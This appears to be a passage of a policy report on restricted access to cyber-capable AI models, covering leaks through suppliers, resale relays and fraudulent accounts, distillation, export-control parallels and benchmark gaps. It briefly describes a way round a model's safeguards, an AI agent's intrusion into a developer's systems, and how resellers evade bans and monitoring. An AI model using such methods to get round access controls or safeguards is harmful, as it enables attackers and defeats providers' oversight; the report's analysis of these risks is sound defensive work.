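In the last column, the chance falls to 0.05% for both suppliers and approved organisations. At that level, a programme of 200 organisations is about as hard to break into as a programme of 50 with ordinary security and no suppliers. A developer that insists on strong security everywhere can therefore admit many more defenders for the same risk. But it will find this much harder to require of a supplier's supplier, because it has no contract with that company and may not know its name.

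The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect because it treats every break-in as independent. Many organisations share the same few suppliers, so there are fewer separate ways in than the table implies. But one break-in at a shared supplier could expose dozens of approved organisations at once.

Anthropic also had trouble with a partner's systems during some of its cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake left the test machines connected to the internet, although the model had been told they weren't. Neither company noticed until Anthropic added more monitoring. No outsider broke in, but the mistake shows how long a fault can last when two companies share responsibility for a system.

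### How quickly anyone notices

Attackers can move fast once they have a login. *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits* (Desai, 2026) describes a case investigated by Sysdig in which an intruder went from first access to full administrator rights in under ten minutes, then targeted the victim's hosted AI models. In a case from Google's September report, attackers broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

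Detection is often much slower:

- The Discord group had Mythos Preview for at least two weeks, and Anthropic's statement suggests that it was responding to an outside report.
- Okta's software architect learned of the theft from a bill.
- A China-linked espionage group, which Google suspects of running open-weight models on hijacked servers, stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, as Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports.

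In October, researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's own systems in under 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, but no model weights. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

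By the earlier method, a two-week leak would cause about 4% of a year's extra harm, because two weeks is about 4% of a year. That estimate is probably far too low for a model like Mythos, because attackers can keep using saved exploits after they lose access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning, and a two-week leak would give a hostile group 14 nights to do the same.

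Bills are an unreliable way to detect this kind of theft. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, $1,000 buys 25 million tokens. A large bank might not notice an extra $1,000, and a Glasswing member using free credits might not get a bill at all. Spending caps help against thieves who resell access in bulk, but an attacker who wants a few good exploits can easily stay below them.

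Short-lived credentials work better, especially against theft for resale. If a thief steals a credential at a random point in its life, the chance that it still works after a given delay is its lifetime minus the delay, divided by its lifetime.

| Lifetime of the credential | Still works after 4 hours | Still works after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Over 99% | 96% |
| 7 days | 98% | 43% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% |

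Anthropic's Defense Access tier limits API keys to seven days, so more than half of the stolen keys that took four days to reach a buyer would expire before they arrived. The limit would hardly affect a thief who used a key the afternoon it was stolen, which may be why Anthropic is about to stop accepting keys on that tier. Hour-long credentials stop both the buyer and the thief, unless the malware is still on the computer and can copy each new one. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, ties the login to one machine so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support it, but websites have to add support too.

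A developer can also accept requests only from a list of known internet addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber. This would stop most people who buy a stolen key. It wouldn't have stopped the attackers in Google's six-hour case, because they worked from inside the victim's cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that their traffic came from the victim's own addresses. To catch an intruder like that, someone has to notice unusual activity on the account. Anthropic concluded from its testing mistake that watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Watching logs would probably reveal a stolen account sooner too, if the vendor or customer keeps them.

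## How much model access is resold to people the provider never vetted?

The best-documented market for resold model access is in China. Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models there, but resellers offer them openly, often at a fraction of the official price. Nobody has measured the size of the whole trade. Resellers clearly sell ordinary Claude access on a large scale, but nobody appears to have publicly documented resale of Mythos or OpenAI's restricted cyber models.

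### Who sells and who buys

Chinese developers call a reseller's server a "transfer station", or relay. It forwards a customer's request to a model such as Claude through an account registered abroad, then sends back the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, May 2026) describes a market with three layers. Suppliers collect accounts in bulk. Operators run the transfer stations, take payments and replace accounts that Anthropic closes. Customers include students, professors, software developers, companies, and small resellers who buy wholesale and resell on shopping sites such as Taobao. Few participants handle more than one or two steps of the process, so when Anthropic shuts out one operator, the suppliers and customers can move to another.

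Several figures hint at the size of the trade:

- In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.
- The ten busiest relays tracked by the website Vectoral receive 3.6 million visits a month between them. This comes from an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which Willison (2026) summarised in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* and skybrian excerpted at more length.
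- The top Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites has completed more than 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

None of these figures is a count of users. One customer may visit a relay every day, and a transaction may be worth only a few dollars. But the market seems to be growing. The Indian news agency IANS reported in October that it was expanding rapidly (*Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, 2026), and Dagher, Xiao and Feldman also describe it as growing (*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

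Lenhard found that these buyers mainly want cheap usage, a way around the regional ban, or data for training other models. Most are not attackers, so the size of the market is a poor measure of the harm it causes. Its size does show how easily someone can use an American model without the provider learning who they are.

### How resellers undercut the official price

Qian found that one yuan, about 14 US cents, usually bought a dollar's worth of usage at official prices. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60, or less than 2% of the official price. A seller who paid Anthropic in full would lose money on sales at these prices, so the seller must be getting the usage for less, delivering something else, or earning money in another way.

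Qian reports that resellers farm free trial credits and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, and that some use accounts bought with stolen payment cards. Resellers may also pass off a cheaper model as the one the customer ordered, and they can keep customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers say the profit comes from selling the conversations, but Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically.

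A higher price may buy a more reliable service. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the most reputable relays charge $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20 and still struggles to compete. If that is right, ordinary customers are willing to pay nearly 80% more for Claude than for a domestic substitute. This is one anecdotal comparison, and it doesn't show how much more useful Claude is for hacking.

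The trade in conversations also makes resold access unattractive to careful attackers. Anyone who plans a break-in through a transfer station reveals the plan to its operator, who could sell it or use it for blackmail. CNAS cites a congressional committee's finding that two major operators route traffic over China Telecom and China Unicom networks. Chinese law requires carriers to cooperate with the security services, so a Russian or Iranian intelligence agency would probably rather steal an account than use a transfer station.

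### Distillation and the network of 20,000 accounts

Some buyers want a strong model's answers so they can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. Anthropic and OpenAI object when a competitor does it through fraudulent accounts.

According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also reported that a single proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That network also carried unrelated customers' requests, so not all of its accounts were collecting data for AI companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren 2026, *America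 Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of that would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model. A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times as much, which is still a lot of data. But CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside these companies can measure how much the data improved their models. It infers a large benefit partly from the effort the companies put in.

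Distillation matters for misuse mainly because it can improve the attacker's substitute. If a company trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, that model may have some of Claude's abilities without Claude's safeguards. This would lower D, Claude's advantage over the substitute, for every attacker, including those who never bought an account.

Restricted access probably makes bulk distillation harder. To produce 16 million exchanges, each of the 75 users on a full Anthropic Red Team account would have to make about 213,000. Smaller campaigns are more feasible. Google detected one that used just over 100,000 prompts to extract a model's reasoning, which would be about 1,300 per user on the same account. An approved customer could run that many in automated sessions without looking very unusual.

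### What buyers actually receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unofficial services deliver what they advertise. They identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers and chose three popular ones. At each, they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They then put the same questions to the purchased and official versions and compared the answers.

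The gap between official and unofficial versions was largest for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official version scored 83.82% and the three unofficial ones averaged about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, the unofficial versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official one.

Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model by sending it selected prompts and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. For example, two services sold a model as GPT-5, but its answers were more like those of a small Chinese open-weight model. In a separate test where Zhang and colleagues knew which model was running, fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest service only 3% of the time.

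Not all of these results suggest fraud. In four of the 11 failures, the answers resembled a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. Gemini-2.5-flash, whose medical accuracy fell sharply for unknown reasons, matched the correct fingerprint at all three services.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services and decline to extend their results to the other 14, although Qian describes the study as an audit of 17 services that found widespread model swapping. They also didn't test Claude, so the study can't show what share of resold Claude access is fake. Its more limited finding, that a customer often can't tell which model is answering, is still important.

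A seller who advertises Mythos 5.2 therefore may not have it. Sellers are more tempted to cheat than with an ordinary model, because hardly any buyer has an official Mythos account for comparison. A seller could forward requests to the publicly available Fable 5.2. If the buyer noticed the refusals, the seller could switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which would answer anything but do the work less well. In either case, the buyer would gain no uplift from Mythos.

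Counting leaks from advertisements would therefore overestimate q. Better evidence would be a live demonstration of something no public model can or will do, ideally matched with the developer's own records.

### What resale does to monitoring and bans

When a request comes through a transfer station, the provider sees the station's account and internet address instead of the customer's. Qian argues that this undermines monitoring, since the provider can't connect harmful behaviour to a person. An attacker can also spread an operation over several accounts, where its steps are mixed in with other customers' homework and coding requests.

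A request sent through a transfer station still reaches Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers, unless the seller has swapped in another model. Qian therefore goes too far in saying that the station, not the provider, controls inference (running the model). As CNAS points out, whoever hosts the model can still see the prompt, and live classifiers can block it. Resale mostly damages monitoring that looks for patterns across many requests.

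Bans do little lasting damage to these resellers. Qian reports that suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours. CloseAI, a large relay company, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. Bans may raise prices and drive away some casual customers, but they won't deter an attacker who expects to earn thousands of dollars from the model.

The same trade would be harder with restricted models because a closed account would cost much more to replace. Suppose an ordinary account costs $5 to replace and lasts five days before the provider closes it. The reseller needs a margin of $1 a day to cover the loss. To get into Anthropic's Red Team tier, a reseller without a real security business would have to build or buy a convincing one. If that cost $50,000 and the account lasted 20 days, the reseller would need $2,500 a day. These figures are invented, but the gap would remain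 large under most plausible ones.

### Does the market reach restricted models?

The evidence above concerns models on general sale. No public report appears to document anyone selling access to Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview reportedly got in with help from a member who worked for a contractor, not by buying access from a reseller.

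TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (June 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, relays a Semafor news story that connects the US export controls on Mythos with concerns that a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's models. The group might have used a reseller, but a stolen login or a front company would fit the report equally well.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody resells these models. Ordinary resellers need thousands of customers, so they advertise on public websites and compete on price. Someone with a genuine Red Team account would do better to sell quietly to a few rich buyers, such as a ransomware gang or a government. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice those sales until an arrest or a leak.

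People who already have approval are best placed to start reselling model access. A dishonest employee or a failing security firm would not have to pay $50,000 for a front company, and would mainly risk losing a job or contract, or being prosecuted. If the firm had zero data retention, Anthropic would be less likely to notice that strangers were using the account.

Large-scale resellers could more easily get access to Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which includes Mythos 5.2 and is open to individuals. Suppliers already trade in verified identities. Qian reports that brokers recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks, and that a black market once sold iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, for under $30. Defense Access applicants also have to describe their security work, which makes false applications somewhat harder. The tier's remaining safeguards limit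 what a buyer could do, and Anthropic's planned ban on API keys for the tier should make it harder to share one account among many customers.

Resale on that tier could still weaken the main argument for restriction. In the earlier worked example, low-skill attackers would cause 270 units of extra harm with no restriction, 54 under safeguarded public release, and 2.7 under restricted access, where they had only a 1% chance of getting the model. If resale raised that chance to 20%, restricted access would also allow 54 units (20% of 270), and its advantage against this group would disappear. In practice, the chance would have to rise further, because the example assumed no safeguards on the restricted model and Defense Access keeps some.

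### Can the law stop the resellers?

CNAS argues that much of the trade is probably criminal already. Using fraudulent credentials to reach an American service may count as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, and handling the proceeds as money laundering. Jurisdiction is usually the obstacle to enforcement. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, the group that resold stolen Azure accounts, named people in four places. Many relay servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore, and Qian sees little sign that the Chinese government wants to stop its developers from using American models.

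The US Commerce Department could put resellers on its Entity List, and companies would then need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to them. But CNAS noted on 2 June 2026 that the department didn't consider API access a controlled item. A listing might therefore damage a reseller's reputation without legally stopping Anthropic from answering its requests. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over such access.

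Ten days later, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the department's powers may in practice reach further than CNAS thought. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't filter users by nationality in real time. A ban on serving resellers would run into the same difficulty, because Anthropic can refuse only companies it recognises, and transfer stations are set up to prevent recognition.

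CNAS also wants the president to impose sanctions, starting with the resellers and extending to Chinese AI companies if they continue. Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would authorise sanctions and create a public list of offenders. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. Sanctions could hurt a company like CloseAI, which has a brand and claims large corporate customers, but they would do less to a two-person shop that takes payment in yuan and can reopen under another name. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services they studied, and four of the services have since closed.

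Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that Washington has the tools it needs, but Uren writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plan was unlikely to frighten Chinese AI companies. Klaassen objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. This inconsistency could make it harder to win other countries' support, but it doesn't excuse opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and it has no bearing on hacking.

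Better information sharing among providers might help more than sanctions, because an operator that spreads its traffic over OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon shows each of them only part of it. CNAS reports that uncertainty about competition and privacy law discourages companies from sharing information. It recommends official guidance allowing them to share technical signs of abuse, such as internet addresses and coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts. Even so, Lenhard expects stricter identity checks to move the abuse elsewhere, for instance to companies whose customer-service chatbots will answer anything.

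Most of these remedies target distillation, which takes thousands of accounts and often millions of requests. Someone who wants a few working exploits might need only one account for a week, and a campaign against large resellers would be much less likely to affect them. The law is more useful against an approved customer who resells a restricted model. Anthropic knows that customer's name and registered address, and its contract already forbids resale, so it can close the account and bring a claim without waiting for Congress.

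## What does export-control compliance show about determined buyers?

Governments have limited sales of sensitive technology to approved buyers for decades, much longer than the AI developers' programmes have existed, and their export controls have faced richer and more patient buyers. The closest case is the US licence requirement for selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. Smugglers have since moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. But export controls can still be useful despite smuggling if they reduce supply and raise prices, and the chip controls seem to have done both somewhat.

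### How sellers have to screen buyers

An exporter has to consider who the buyer is, what the buyer will use the item for and whether the buyer might pass it on. If the answers point to a controlled country, owner or use, the exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants much the same questions. But export controls still apply to an item after it is sold. A Malaysian firm may need a US licence to resell an American chip to a Chinese company, whereas a contract with Anthropic binds only the customer who signed it.

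Some export rules are even closer to enterprise-only access. In 2024, BIS created a scheme that lets approved data centres get chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host country's government would have to offer assurances. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, buyers of some chips exported to China must run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The cap limits the damage if the checks fail, as do Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation.

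Export controls also have an ownership test like Anthropic's, but such a test does little if sellers are unsure whether it still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in May 2026 guidance that sellers need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. A BIS spokesperson told reporters this had been the rule since 2023. But the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader chip rule, and Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might since have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences.

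### How many chips reached China

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly the low thousands. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, according to its announcement of a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. An error in the 2023 guess could hardly explain the whole increase.

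Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate and compares it with those from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

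The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled to China up to the end of 2025. To estimate how many left legitimate supply chains, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, discounted them for possible errors, and scaled them up to include undetected smuggling. To estimate how many were on sale in China, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each handled. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power), and the second gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

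The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found somewhere between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, and chose a median of about 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as 80%. The known allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of them.

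### Who got past the screening

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

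According to the indictment, the servers went to an intermediary company that had no capacity to store or use so many, and brokers then sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, from shipments in April and May 2025. If the charges are true, people on the seller's side helped the buyer evade the checks, so asking the buyer more questions would not have helped. An AI developer faces the same risk from its own staff and contractors.

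Other cases involve large sums but less proof. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none reached China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

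A buyer's US address is weak evidence of where a product will end up. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This isn't proof of illegal exports.

Smuggling also served small buyers. Epoch AI's cases include a college student who handled six chips, and Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors advertising online in 2024. Dealers can advertise inside China because selling the chips there is legal. A small laboratory that couldn't set up a front company could therefore buy from someone who had. A similar retail market for Mythos would give low-skill attackers access too.

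### How much the controls cut volume and raised prices

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power for AI and about 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's total. How much the controls reduced China's share depends on what it would have bought without them, which nobody can observe. If China would otherwise have had 20% of the total, its share was reduced by 55%, but if it would have had 10%, the reduction was only a tenth. Even that overstates the effect of US policy, because China itself restricted imports of one legal Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025.

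Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a buyer with a fixed budget would get a third to a half fewer chips. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. A markup that large might deter a small company, but a government or a large technology company could pay it.

Russia also kept buying military components despite export controls, but at higher prices. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions, found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That figure measures spending, so it doesn't account for price increases. Economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices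 of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere.

A buyer who spent 10% less at prices 87% higher would receive about half as many goods. This is only an illustration, since the two studies cover different goods and years, and some of the price rise could reflect a change in what Russia bought. Still, it suggests that the controls reduced the amount Russia could buy by much more than the 10% fall in spending implies, though they clearly did not stop it from making weapons.

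### The gap that remote computing opened

A Chinese company could also avoid the chip controls by renting the chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided over the cloud. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore generally let a Chinese customer use chips that required a licence to ship to China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out this computing power, so they understate how much China could use.

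In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal also covered the providers' foreign resellers and would have required reports on some foreign customers' training of AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). It would have been the closest legal equivalent to vetting for a hosted model. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that programmes to deter abuse, based on good cybersecurity practice, would work better than identity checks. The evidence on stolen accounts partly supports the Chamber, because a thief who uses a verified customer's login avoids the identity check. But identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names.

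The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a March 2025 text. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 post from a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as forthcoming. Cloud providers therefore decide for themselves how carefully to check most foreign customers.

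In November 2026, BIS instead issued a rule covering data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to such a data centre. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among linked data centres, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

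The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or other penalties (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule came into force on 19 November, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect.

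Even if the rule works perfectly, it will do little against most misuse of AI. A hacker can run a strong open-weight model on one server with eight chips, about a hundredth of the rule's threshold. The rule is better suited to limiting how many large models Chinese companies can train and serve. It also repealed a control on exporting model weights that the government had never enforced.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

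In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to the use of a hosted model. BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, provided the person couldn't download the software or receive controlled technology. But on 12 June, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

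The directive applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

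Two days later, 54 security professionals and vendors sent a letter asking the government to lift the ban. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they considered finding insecure code a basic feature of coding assistants, and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 among the alternatives. In the earlier formula, they were arguing that D, the model's advantage over the best substitute, was small. Their argument is good for the technique Anthropic described but less convincing for everything Mythos 5 could do, since they acknowledged in the letter that Anthropic's latest models were "quite good" at turning flaws into attacks.

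On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues report in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that the government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. The government set conditions, including that Anthropic report malicious activity. Anthropic had restored both models by 1 July.

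OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was its leading public model.

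With only 20 approved customers, few organisations could leak access. If a determined attacker again had an invented 0.5% chance of breaking into each one, q would be about 10%, compared with 63% for 200 organisations. But nearly all defenders would also lack the model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Such discretion is a serious problem even if the list is secure, because officials could reward political allies or shut out a critic, and an excluded company would have no clear way to appeal.

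### Why nationality is hard to check

Anthropic already had an identity-checking firm that could examine passports, but it had not checked every user's passport. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Many use Claude through an employer's account or another company's software, so Anthropic may know only the paying business's name.

Even vetted organisations would have had trouble. Suppose 10% of people on American security teams are foreign nationals (an invented figure). A team of 75 would then have less than a 0.1% chance of having none, and a team of 25 about a 7% chance. Nearly every organisation would therefore have to check and exclude individual employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for this purpose. Such checks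 are feasible with a short list of named users, which may be one reason Mythos 5 could return before Fable 5.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A ban on foreigners would exclude defenders at Glasswing organisations in more than 15 countries, but not the three Americans who worked for security firms and carried out ransomware attacks. The ban would make more sense if the only concern were foreign intelligence agencies, but an agency could recruit an American or steal an American's login.

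The ban showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic announced the shutdown on the same day the directive arrived. The sudden withdrawal also hurt defenders, who lost both models for at least two weeks while attackers could still use GPT-5.5 and Kimi.

### Where chips and hosted models differ

Restricted access to a hosted model should be easier to enforce than a chip ban in two respects. Anthropic can close a leaked account, but the US government can't switch off a smuggled chip, which may run for years in a data centre that no American inspector can enter. Anthropic also often has records of the account's use, while BIS may not discover a diverted shipment until long after it has arrived.

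But a small leak matters much more with a model than with chips. A company that gets a third of the chips it wants has a third of the computing power, which may delay its next model by months, whereas an attacker needs only one stolen login to use the whole model. Halving the number of leaked Mythos accounts might therefore make little difference to an intelligence agency, even though halving the supply of chips would be a considerable success.

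Smuggled chips are scarce because each one has to come from a factory and cross a border, so they cost more than legal ones. Resellers of ordinary Claude models, however, charge less than the official price. Access to restricted models would probably be priced more like smuggled chips, since approved accounts are hard to replace.

The chip trade also took time to grow, and seems to have become large only in 2024, more than a year after the controls began. Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026, so the absence of a visible resale market by December is weak evidence that none will develop if the restriction lasts for years. The absence is more reassuring if the restriction lasts only months, because if a public model soon does the same work, buyers may lose interest in the restricted one before a market develops.

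## What do attackers use when they are kept out?

An attacker who can't get a restricted model can try a rival's public model, which has safeguards, or download an open-weight model, which is less capable but has safeguards that are easy to remove. In 2026, a public model matched Claude Mythos Preview on many hacking tests within about three weeks, but was clearly worse at building exploits. Open-weight models took roughly four to five months to do similar work.

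### How close the public models came

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

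AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. A difference of one success in ten attempts means very little, so the two models were about equal on these tests.

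The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap with ExploitBench. In this test, a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible steps the model achieves, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The US figures in the table come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

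| Model | Who could use it | UK expert tasks | US capture-the-flag | US ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | 68.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | 71.4% | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public, with safeguards | – | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open-weight) | – | 39.3% | 21.4% |

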